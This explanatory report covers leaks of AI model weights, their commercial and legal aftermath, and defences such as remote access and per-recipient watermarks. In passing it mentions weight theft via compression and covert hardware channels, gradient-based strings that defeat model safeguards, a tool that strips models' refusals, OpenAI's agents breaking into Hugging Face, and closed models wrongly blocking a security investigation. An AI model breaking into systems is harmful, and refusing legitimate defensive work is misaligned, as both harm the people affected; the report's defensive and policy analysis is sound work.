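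The senators asked Meta nine questions and gave it nine days to answer. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA only through an API. A developer with no written risk assessment would have found these questions embarrassing. But the senators also accepted that open models help research and keep a few large companies from dominating AI.

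The Senate letter seems to have done Meta little harm. It was a request with no legal force of its own. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2.

There is less evidence about investors and customers. Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024, less than five months after miqu leaked, so the leak evidently didn't deter its investors. A company that stores other people's models, such as Fireworks AI, would probably lose more trust from a leak, because it would expose its customers' work.

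### Why Meta gave its models away

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg explained why the company published its Llama models. He said that outside developers make the software safer and cheaper to run, and that Meta can more easily use other companies' inventions if they build on its designs. He also said that publishing helps Meta recruit researchers, many of whom want to work on open systems.

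Zuckerberg gave an example of the outside help in Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), which came out with Llama 3. The smallest Llama 3 model had 8 billion weights, and he wanted one with 1 or 2 billion for simple, fast tasks. Meta was using its chips to train the 405-billion-weight version, so he suggested that the community might make the smaller models. He also said that Meta's AI research over the previous decade had helped outsiders create things that improved Meta's products.

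The economic argument behind this is that AI models are complements to Meta's social networks, which use them to recommend posts, make pictures and answer questions. Two products are complements if people use them together, so a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. If Meta spent $10 billion a year on running models and outsiders found a way to run them 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $1 billion a year. Rivals would get the same improvement, but Meta could still gain more than they did if it used models more.

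Zuckerberg made a similar case in an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, which suppliers then adopted. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, because he had disliked the limits Apple put on Meta's phone apps. Because Meta didn't sell access to its models, he argued, releasing them didn't undercut its revenue the way it would for a company like OpenAI.

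Meta still kept some control over Llama 2 through its licence. Companies could use the model commercially, but those whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released had to ask Meta for permission. This mainly affected Meta's largest rivals.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. The July version, Muse Spark 1.1, started a price war by undercutting competitors, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Meta was now selling access to Muse Spark, so Zuckerberg's argument about revenue no longer applied to this model. In August Meta released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, so it can still get outside help with that model without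 giving away the one it sells.

### Did the leak make Meta more open?

Meta shared LLaMA only with approved researchers in February 2023. The weights leaked in March, and Meta published Llama 2 in July. The timing suggests that the leak may have contributed to Llama 2's release, but doesn't prove it. By June, the press was already reporting plans for a commercial version, as in VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*.

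Meta had often published its AI work before LLaMA. It had given away PyTorch, a programming library widely used by AI researchers. In May 2022 it published the smaller versions of an earlier language model, OPT, and offered the largest to approved researchers. It also restricted access to LLaMA, the more cautious of the two approaches.

Zuckerberg also made a commercial argument that didn't depend on the leak. He said on an earnings call in April 2023 that Meta would benefit if the industry adopted its tools because, unlike some competitors, it wasn't selling cloud computing. This was almost eight weeks after the leak, so it doesn't show what he thought beforehand.

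The leak may have made the decision easier. Once anyone could get LLaMA, strictly controlling a somewhat better successor would have protected less. Hobbyists had also shown how quickly they could improve a model, most clearly with llama.cpp. But Meta could see the demand without the leak. When it launched Llama 2, it said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version.

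Most likely, Meta already had commercial reasons to release Llama 2's weights, and the leak sped up the decision. Meta's later choice to keep Muse Spark private fits this explanation, since its policy changed again when it had a model to sell. Internal plans from before March 2023 could settle the question, but none are public. If Meta had intended to restrict Llama 2 as well, the leak probably changed its plans.

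### How Mistral responded to miqu

Mistral first became known for giving models away. It released Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral that December by posting magnet links on X with almost no explanation. The links attracted attention and cost very little. Mistral kept other models, such as Mistral Medium, for paying customers.

When miqu leaked, Mensch joked about it instead of demanding its removal. VentureBeat reports that he opened a pull request on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". On X he added that Mistral had made good progress since training the model and told people to "stay tuned", so he also used the leak to advertise the next model.

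Commenters on his pull request, *Might consider attribution*, liked the response. One called the affair "a big PR win for Mistral", and another said that leaking models was uncool but they loved how the company had handled it. A takedown would probably have annoyed these people and achieved little.

Mensch's good humour also encouraged people to ask for more. Several wanted the full 16-bit weights, arguing that Mistral had nothing left to protect. Another user angrily replied that miqu was a stolen test model and that nobody was entitled to more. Somebody bet a dollar that Mistral would release the full weights of Mistral Medium within seven days, but it didn't. In late February 2024, Mistral launched Mistral Large, then its best model, and kept those weights private too.

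### Are some leaks deliberate publicity?

Some users suspected Mistral of staging the miqu leak, and the US senators came close to suggesting the same of Meta. They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. But they mainly accused Meta of carelessness, and a company that expects a leak and doesn't much mind it hasn't necessarily arranged it.

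Messages or upload records showing that the developer arranged the posting, or testimony from someone involved, would be much better evidence of a staged leak than good publicity or a relaxed reply from the developer. Neither of those shows staging, since a genuine leak of a strong model attracts the same attention and the developer can't recall the files in either case. Evidence against staging would include a forensic watermark that points to a real recipient, especially if an outsider checked it, or a lawsuit against that person.

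Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked and blamed a customer's employee, but Mistral has not publicly named the customer or shown how it traced the copy. The files fit his story fairly well. A company looking for publicity would more naturally release its latest model under its own name, whereas miqu was old, quantised and unlabelled. But a company would also lose the least by giving away an old, quantised model. The leak was probably genuine, but outsiders cannot verify that a customer's employee was responsible.

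Meta sent takedown requests after LLaMA leaked, which is weak evidence that it did not stage the leak, since a company hiding its involvement might do the same. The source of the Llama 3.1 leak is unknown, but Meta was already going to publish that model the next day with plenty of publicity. Stability AI was also planning to officially release both of its leaked models.

The NovelAI leak is the hardest to explain as a publicity stunt. The company reported a break-in, lost source code as well as weights, and had to compete with a free copy of a model it was selling. No known case has records or testimony proving that the developer leaked the weights deliberately, and only the evidence in NovelAI's case comes close to ruling that out.

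### How quickly a leaked model loses value

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that holds, a leading closed model has about four months before people can legally download something as good. A leak during this time costs the developer part of its lead. A rough estimate of the loss is

loss = M × (4 − t)

where t is the model's age in months and M is the extra profit it earns each month while nothing equally good is free. If M is $200 million, a leak on release day costs $800 million and a leak after three months costs $200 million. After four months the formula gives no further loss.

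The real loss could be smaller, because most companies wouldn't knowingly build a product on stolen weights, and few people have the hardware to run the largest models. It could also be larger if rivals study the weights and catch up sooner with the developer's next model. Four months is also an average. An open model may match a closed one at writing text long before it does at harder tasks, so customers who need those tasks done will keep paying.

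Mensch said that Miqu's main training had finished on the day Mistral 7B came out, about four months before the leak. Mistral had already moved on to better models by the time Miqu leaked, which helps explain why he could joke about it.

NovelAI eventually published its leaked model itself. The upload history of *nai-anime-v1-full* on Hugging Face begins on 20 August, apparently in 2024, almost two years after the break-in. On its page there, NovelAI describes the model as its "oldest anime model" and offers it for research and personal use, but forbids commercial use. The company also published the restricted version of that model and an early model for pictures of animal characters.

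Neither the page nor the subscriber guide explains why, but the order of the releases suggests a reason. According to an earlier version of the guide, NovelAI still offered V2 to subscribers after publishing V1. It later retired and published V2, while V3 and newer models remain for subscribers only. V2 isn't known to have leaked, so the company seems to publish models once it stops selling them. Free copies of V1 had been circulating for so long that NovelAI had little left to lose by releasing it officially. The official release also gave hobbyists a copy they could trust and permission to use it.

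### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American companies argued publicly over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. The argument was about deliberate releases, but a leak raises the same questions because it also makes the weights public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing US research through distillation.

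On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against such restrictions. Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) gives more than 50, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) gives 77. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270. Google and OpenAI joined after the first version.

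The companies argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own models or depending on a single supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also pointed out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them makes each failure more serious.

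Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a post for the company on 27 July, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing to stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

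Amodei disagreed with the companies about who benefits most from wide access. He thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He wanted tests before release to decide such questions case by case.

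An example from computer security supports the companies' case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models for the investigation instead. Still, one investigation doesn't show that defenders gain more overall. Software is also much easier to repair than people are to vaccinate, so each side may be right about a different field.

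Both also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers, so free models can increase their sales. Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. The accusation doesn't fit Amodei's published position very well, since he opposed a ban. However, compulsory tests could delay or block some open releases.

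### A middle course

Kimi K3's licence shows how a developer can publish weights and still earn money from them. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, citing VentureBeat, reports that a company earning over $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer the model to others as a service. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Companies can use the model internally without restriction, and building it into a customer-service chatbot doesn't count as offering it as a service.

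The terms target the companies that could take the most business from Moonshot, those that would run Kimi K3 on their own servers and sell access to it. Everyone else can use the model almost freely, which helps it spread. Meta's Llama 2 licence worked similarly but set its limit by number of users, not revenue.

The size of the files also helps Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.5 TB even at a little over 4 bits each, so most organisations will find it easier to pay a hosting company to run it. Hosting companies are also the easiest users for Moonshot to find, because they have to advertise the model to sell access to it.

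## Can a leaked model be taken down?

A developer can usually get a leaked model removed from a large website, but not from torrents or private disks. The developer typically sends the website a takedown notice, a formal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Websites generally comply, although no US court is known to have decided whether copyright covers weights.

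### How a takedown notice works

Copyright infringement can be expensive in the US, where damages can reach $150,000 for a single claim. The DMCA spares websites this risk for material their users post, as long as they follow its procedure for complaints. GitHub explains in its guide to the law how it does this:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the copy is unauthorised.
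2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, publishes it without personal details and passes it to the user. If the complaint covers only some files, the user has about one business day to remove them.
3. GitHub disables the project if the user does nothing, or without waiting if the complaint covers the whole project.
4. The user can send a counter-notice, which claims that the removal was a mistake.
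5. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit. Otherwise, GitHub restores the project.

GitHub doesn't investigate who is right in a copyright dispute. The sender of a takedown notice must swear that they are authorized to act for the rights holder, but they don't have to prove that the copyright is valid. Notices about weights therefore work as long as nobody objects. People who share leaked models have good reason not to object, because a counter-notice must include their name and address and goes to the company that might sue them.

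Users with less to hide sometimes get their work back. GitHub disabled Multi Theft Auto, an unofficial modification for the Grand Theft Auto games, after it was accused in a takedown notice of sharing leaked source code. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* reports that GitHub restored the project when Take-Two, the games' parent company, didn't sue.

A popular project may also have hundreds of forks, which are other users' copies of it on GitHub. The copyright owner normally has to list each one. If there are more than 100 repositories (project folders), the owner can instead state that it has checked a representative number and believes most infringe as much as the original. GitHub may then disable all of them.

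### Notices from Meta and NovelAI

Soon after LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies that users had uploaded. But one converted copy stayed on the site for months, and Alpaca-LoRA, the hobbyist version of Stanford's chatbot, downloaded it automatically.

On 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, OpSec Online sent GitHub a notice on Meta's behalf about llama-dl, Shawn Presser's tool for downloading the weights. The tool was a short program that fetched the files from elsewhere, so removing it didn't delete any weights. Meta accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads, wording that covered such a tool. The notice also included the statement about representative forks, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network (GitHub, 2023).

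Somebody later posted a draft counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March. A chatbot apparently wrote it, because the prompt is still at the top. The sender's name, address and telephone number are left blank, so GitHub could not have accepted it in that form. GitHub publishes the counter-notices it receives, and there is no known filed version of this one. Probably nobody sent it, and Meta never had to defend its claim in court.

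NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan, had already tried the same approach in November 2022, when it complained to Google about notebooks that distributed the leaked checkpoints. The notebooks were on Colab, a service that runs users' programs on Google's computers. In one complaint, Anlatan said it had to enter a different address because Google's form wouldn't accept a Colab one. Google's response is not public.

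Later that month Anlatan complained to GitHub about a project that made the leaked image generator run on graphics cards with little memory. The notice (GitHub, 2022) covers the project and 23 forks. Anlatan objected to links to the leaked software and to a copy of its server code, and said it had caught the same user once before. Sixteen of the forks have "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven have "ImageAI". The owner had probably renamed the project, perhaps to make it harder to find.

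### Does copyright cover weights?

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. It doesn't protect facts, ideas or methods. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it took effort but no creativity. So the millions of dollars Meta spent on computing for LLaMA don't by themselves give it a copyright in the weights.

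The law scholars Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely not copyrightable. The most obvious obstacle to copyright is the lack of a human author. Training software, not anyone at Meta, set the values of LLaMA's 65 billion weights by adjusting them to reduce the model's errors.

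In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, the ruling doesn't settle how much a person must contribute when people and software make something together.

Weights are also functional, because each number matters only for its effect on the model's answers. Under a rule lawyers call merger, copyright doesn't protect expression when there are very few ways to express the same idea. The draft counter-notice for llama-dl relied partly on this rule, but the rule fits weights poorly because many different sets of numbers can produce roughly the same abilities. If a developer repeats a training run from a different random starting point, it gets very different numbers and a model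 that is about as good. However, no person chose between these sets of numbers for creative reasons, which weakens the developer's copyright claim.

The best argument for copyright protection is that, before training starts, people select the texts, decide how much of each to include and design the architecture. Copyright can protect a creative selection and arrangement of material, as it does for an anthology of poems. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered a picture on this basis, because its maker had selected and combined AI-generated pieces.

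However, nobody can see the choice of training texts by looking at the weights, the way a reader can see an editor's choices in an anthology. Developers also make most of these choices for a functional reason, to improve the model's performance. Software companies can claim copyright in the machine-readable version of a program, even though another program produced it, because it translates code a person wrote. That reasoning doesn't cover weights, which don't translate anything a person wrote.

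The case against copyright protection for weights is therefore stronger, at least for an ordinary language model. In November 2025, two European courts ruled on a related question, whether weights contain copies of other people's works. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights.

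Developers may prefer not to test whether copyright protects weights. A US company normally has to register a work before suing over it, so a serious counter-notice could force the company to ask the Copyright Office whether weights qualify. The defendant could also ask about the training data. Meta had trained LLaMA partly on Books3, Presser's collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them in copyright. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarises a Business Insider report that contrasted Meta's notice with the company's arguments against other people's copyright claims. The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't affect whether weights are protected.

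### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law suits weights better because it requires no human author. US law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a developer's own servers clearly qualify. Weights in a gated release may also qualify if the recipients have promised to keep them confidential, though this is harder to argue when there are thousands of recipients.

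A trade secret claim depends on secrecy, which public posting destroys. The developer can still sue the person who took or posted the weights, because the weights were secret at the time. Its claim against a stranger who downloads them later is much weaker, because by then anyone can get them.

In 1999 people began posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, on hundreds of websites. The film and electronics industries' licensing body sued in California under trade-secret law and won an early order against the posters. In 2004 an appeals court rejected that order because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Model weights shared by torrent with thousands of downloaders would raise the same problem within hours.

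### Breach of licence

A developer can also sue a recipient who breaks the terms of a licence, even if it doesn't own a copyright in the model. In the miqu leak, Mistral presumably had an agreement with the customer whose employee posted the model. But the developer has to find the person or company that agreed to the terms, and people who download a torrent from 4chan usually haven't agreed to any.

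Some developers try to get round this by stating that anyone who uses the model accepts the terms. A court would probably want evidence that the user had seen them. Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also reserves Meta's ownership of the model and divides the rights in modified versions between Meta and the licensee. Such an agreement can settle ownership between the two parties, but it can't create a copyright that binds everybody else.

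Henderson and Lemley also see an obstacle in federal copyright law, which overrides some state contract claims that would do the same job as copyright. A claim over a promise not to copy the weights might be one of these, so a court could reject it even against someone who had signed the contract.

Meta could easily identify the users involved in a recent dispute. In 2026 a firm representing the company sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes a program that stops models from refusing requests. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's Reddit announcement, Heretic removed every altered version of Llama from the collections it controlled. It also set up a copy of its program on a site hosted in Germany and planned more, so that it wouldn't depend on a single host.

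AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says that Meta's exact claims are not public but probably concern the Llama licence. These models hadn't leaked, since Meta had published the originals, and a project with a public name had good reason to comply. Heretic can still alter any Llama model on a user's own computer, and the notice didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

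### Criminal law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer. It could apply to whoever got into NovelAI's repositories, but probably not to an approved LLaMA applicant who shared the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't broken this law when he searched a database in return for a bribe, because his job entitled him to use it. An approved applicant is likewise entitled to download the weights, so any offence would be in sharing them.

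Prosecutors can also charge people with stealing trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

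Ding's case still shows that someone who takes AI secrets from an employer can face years in prison. But prosecutors knew who he was, and Google's information had not become public. No one is publicly known to have been charged over any of the six well-known weight leaks. Criminal law may deter employees and punish a thief, but a conviction wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

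### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 31 March 2026. It had a better copyright claim than Meta because copyright has covered computer code for decades. The code connects Claude to a user's files and tools, and *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) confirms that the leak included no weights.

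Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code contained a 60-megabyte source map, a type of file programmers use to find errors. Anyone could use it to reconstruct the original code. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* reports that about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code became public, and that a post on X claiming to link to them had more than 30 million views.

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice that included the statement about representative forks, and GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic then said that the takedown had affected more projects than intended and cut its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That was about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

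*Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, in The Decoder, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that 8,000 copies were removed, although its headline suggests that this many survived the takedowns. Anthropic soon withdrew most of its takedown request, so the figure isn't a reliable count of leaked copies either.

Anthropic had sent such notices before. In March 2025, GitHub applied one to 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025), and it applied another, about files from Claude Code, to 15.

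The 2026 notices didn't stop a rewritten version of the program. Within hours of the leak, a developer used OpenAI's Codex to produce Claw-Code, which rewrites the program's core in another programming language. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports that 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it in one day and that it was still available two weeks later. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's files, according to Heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Copyright protects a program's text but not what the program does, so a truly independent version would be legal, though a close translation of the leaked code might not be.

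Even Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code is open to challenge, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it. Freire thinks the code may still qualify for copyright, depending on how much people contributed. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, says Anthropic's trade-secret claim is weak because the company itself published the file. A developer that exposed its weights by mistake would have the same problem.

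### What does removal achieve?

Removal makes a leaked model harder to find. It no longer appears in searches on Hugging Face or GitHub, and a beginner may not bother to look for a torrent. No study has measured how many people give up. Removal probably has the most effect in the first few hours, before enthusiasts have made their own copies. Meta sent its notice about llama-dl long after that.

If a model is shared by torrent, its developer can ask websites to delete the magnet links. The developer could also use downloaders' IP addresses to pursue them one at a time, as film companies have done, but no AI developer is known to have tried this over leaked weights.

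Legal threats deter companies more than hobbyists, because a business that builds a product on leaked weights has money to lose, and its customers and investors may ask where the model came from. These threats become weaker once people merge the leaked model with others. To stop Replicate from running Anything V3, for example, NovelAI would first have to prove that the file contains its weights.

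Meta probably did more to reduce use of the leaked LLaMA by publishing Llama 2 than by sending takedown notices, because Llama 2 was a better model that people could use legally.

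## How can weights be shared with outsiders, and a leak traced?

A developer can let outsiders study or use a model without sending them the weights, which makes a leak less likely because fewer copies exist. If it does share the weights, it can hide a different mark in each copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient.

If each of n recipients leaks the model with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

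1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance (p) of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows p for any real release. To keep the chance of a leak below 10% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need p to be below about 1 in 9,500.

In practice, recipients' risks of leaking the model are linked. Twenty researchers at one university may keep it on the same server, where a single break-in would expose it, so they count as roughly one risk instead of twenty. In the extreme case where all 1,000 recipients leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak stays at 0.1%, the same as for one recipient.

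Differences among recipients, however, raise the chance of a leak. One determined leaker among 1,000 recipients makes a leak certain, even if the average chance per recipient is still 0.1%. This is the bigger worry in a gated release, because a developer is unlikely to spot such a person from an application form. When the recipients are companies, as with miqu, the number of approvals also understates how many people could leak the weights.

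### Giving outsiders what they need

Researchers can do the most with a vetted download. They can record activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers), retrain the model, delete parts of it to see what changes, and repeat the work years later. Customers can run it on confidential data without sending the data anywhere. But every recipient has a complete copy, and the developer can't monitor how it is used.

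Vetting is also hard to do well. *Beyond Release* (2025), a study of access to AI systems, warns that a developer that favours certain fields of expertise may miss contributions nobody foresaw. Hobbyists' improvements to LLaMA were contributions of this kind.

Remote access keeps the weights on the developer's servers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently get only black-box access, meaning they can send questions and read the answers. They can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests this way, but can't find out what inside the model causes the refusals.

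A developer can offer deeper access through the same kind of connection. Its server could return activations, or gradients, which show how a small change to each number would affect the answer. Andy Zou's method for finding strings that defeat safeguards needs gradients, so researchers could run it this way without having the weights. They could also retrain the model on the server. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that retraining a model towards a goal the evaluators define helps them find dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Customers have been able to do limited retraining for years, for example by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud.

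The same study warns that activations and gradients may let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Much of what a layer does is multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights, so a person who sees enough inputs and outputs can solve for the table. The largest LLaMA has tables that take 8,192 numbers as input, and 8,192 sufficiently different examples are enough to solve for such a table. The developer can round the values, limit the number of requests or return only averages, but each restriction also rules out some research.

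Remote access has two other weaknesses. Strangers may get in and use the model, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, and the developer can change or withdraw the model, after which nobody else can check the results.

Outside researchers can also work on the developer's own machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes clean rooms, which are isolated environments for examining sensitive material, and clean teams, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions about competition. Researchers could then examine the weights directly without taking them away.

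*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for social media platforms' private data. Researchers would submit a program, the platform would run it in a protected environment, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The paper roughly estimates the cost at $2 million to $5 million. It cites the US Census Bureau's research centres, which support hundreds of projects a year at 37 secure locations.

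Model weights would be harder to handle this way than census data. A reviewer can quickly see that a page of averages contains no private information and is far too small to hide a 130 GB model. But a researcher may legitimately want to take home a retrained model or millions of activations, which are much harder to check. The developer also chooses who may visit, which is awkward for visitors who want to criticise it.

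Some customers can't send their data to a developer's servers, and some devices have to work offline. In these cases, the developer can supply an encrypted copy of the weights that runs only on hardware with confidential computing. The customer's chip sends the developer proof of which software it is running. If the software is approved, the developer releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read.

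The customer can then use the model on its own data but can't inspect or retrain it unless the approved program allows this, so encrypted copies suit businesses better than researchers. The customer also has unlimited time alone with the hardware. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that tampered hardware can secretly transmit a model's weights, though it tested only small models.

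Remote access is enough for most tests of a model's behaviour. A developer could therefore reserve downloads for the few projects that need a copy, which would reduce the number of recipients (n) far more than stricter vetting is likely to reduce the chance that each one leaks the weights (p).

### Writing a recipient's code into the weights

A forensic watermark hides a different code in each recipient's copy. Ten bits are enough for 1,000 recipients, because they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In practice a developer needs more, since quantisation or further training may corrupt some bits, and extra bits let software correct the errors.

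A developer can hide a bit by spreading it over thousands of weights. The developer secretly picks the weights and assigns each a plus or minus sign. To write a 1, it shifts each chosen weight slightly in the direction of its sign, and to write a 0, it shifts each the opposite way. To read the bit, it multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and adds up the results. The small shifts add up, while the weights' ordinary values mostly cancel.

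Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, set the size of the shift at

6σ / √R

where σ is the typical spread of the weights in the layer and R is the number of marked weights. If 10,000 weights carry one bit, each moves by 0.06σ. Together the shifts add up to 600σ, compared with about 100σ from the weights' own random variation, so the bit is easy to read although no single weight has changed much.

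Brown and colleagues mainly studied how far thieves could compress weights before smuggling them out, but they also tested this kind of mark as a defence. They wrote 128 bits into one layer, enough to record where and when that copy was in use. They chose shifts that ordinary training would be unlikely to undo. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on an A100. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole code.

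The defence is certainly cheap, but Brown and colleagues, who conclude that it is also effective, did not test it against anyone trying to remove the mark. A thief who compressed the weights as heavily as the paper describes would also change them much more than this light fine-tuning did.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The developer trains adapters that each make the router pick a particular, rarely used expert when a prompt begins with a secret phrase. Each licensee's code has 16 positions with four possible values each, which allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The developer trains 64 adapters once, one for each value at each position,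 and adds the 16 that match a licensee's code to that licensee's copy, so no copy needs its own training.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Given the leaked weights, they identified the right licensee every time, even among 10,000. They could also read the code from a model's answers alone, and completely recovered 234 of 240 codes using 128 questions for each copy. The unmarked originals produced no false alarms, but the test was too small to show how rare false alarms would be.

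The mark also lowers accuracy. On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on four kinds of task, but one model's score on school maths problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, a drop that a paying customer might notice.

### What happens to a mark when people change the model?

People who get a leaked model soon quantise, retrain and merge it, so a useful mark has to survive all of this. Liu and colleagues' marks did well in most of their tests:

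| Change to the copy | Code positions read correctly |
|---|---|
| Router quantised to 8 or 4 bits | At least 96.9%, from the router's choices |
| Marked weights quantised to 4 bits | At least 84.4%, from answers alone |
| Fine-tuning for 300 steps | At least 98%, from the router's choices |
| A quarter of the experts deleted | 69% to 77% from the router's choices, 100% from the weights |

Deleting experts does the most damage because it removes the ones the secret phrases are supposed to activate. The adapters are still in the weights, so a developer that has the leaked file can find them by comparing it with the original. The fine-tuning test was mild, with two examples per step and 600 in total, while the Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000.

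The results are less clear for merging. A merge that takes 30% of its weights from a marked copy and the rest from an unmarked relative keeps only 30% of the mark's strength. In the example with 10,000 weights, the signal would fall from six times the random variation to 1.8 times, and a second merge could easily make it too weak to detect. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can each make current watermarks in a model's text undetectable. Text watermarks serve a different purpose from marks in the weights, but the researchers also found no standard test of how well marks survive several changes in a row, which is what usually happens to a leaked model.

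### Secret prompts

A developer can also train each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. If a company offers a suspicious chatbot, the developer can test it with those prompts without seeing the weights. This works better than common text watermarks, in which software influences the choice of words as the model writes. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) points out that such watermarks need a specific procedure for choosing words, which anyone running the weights can replace.

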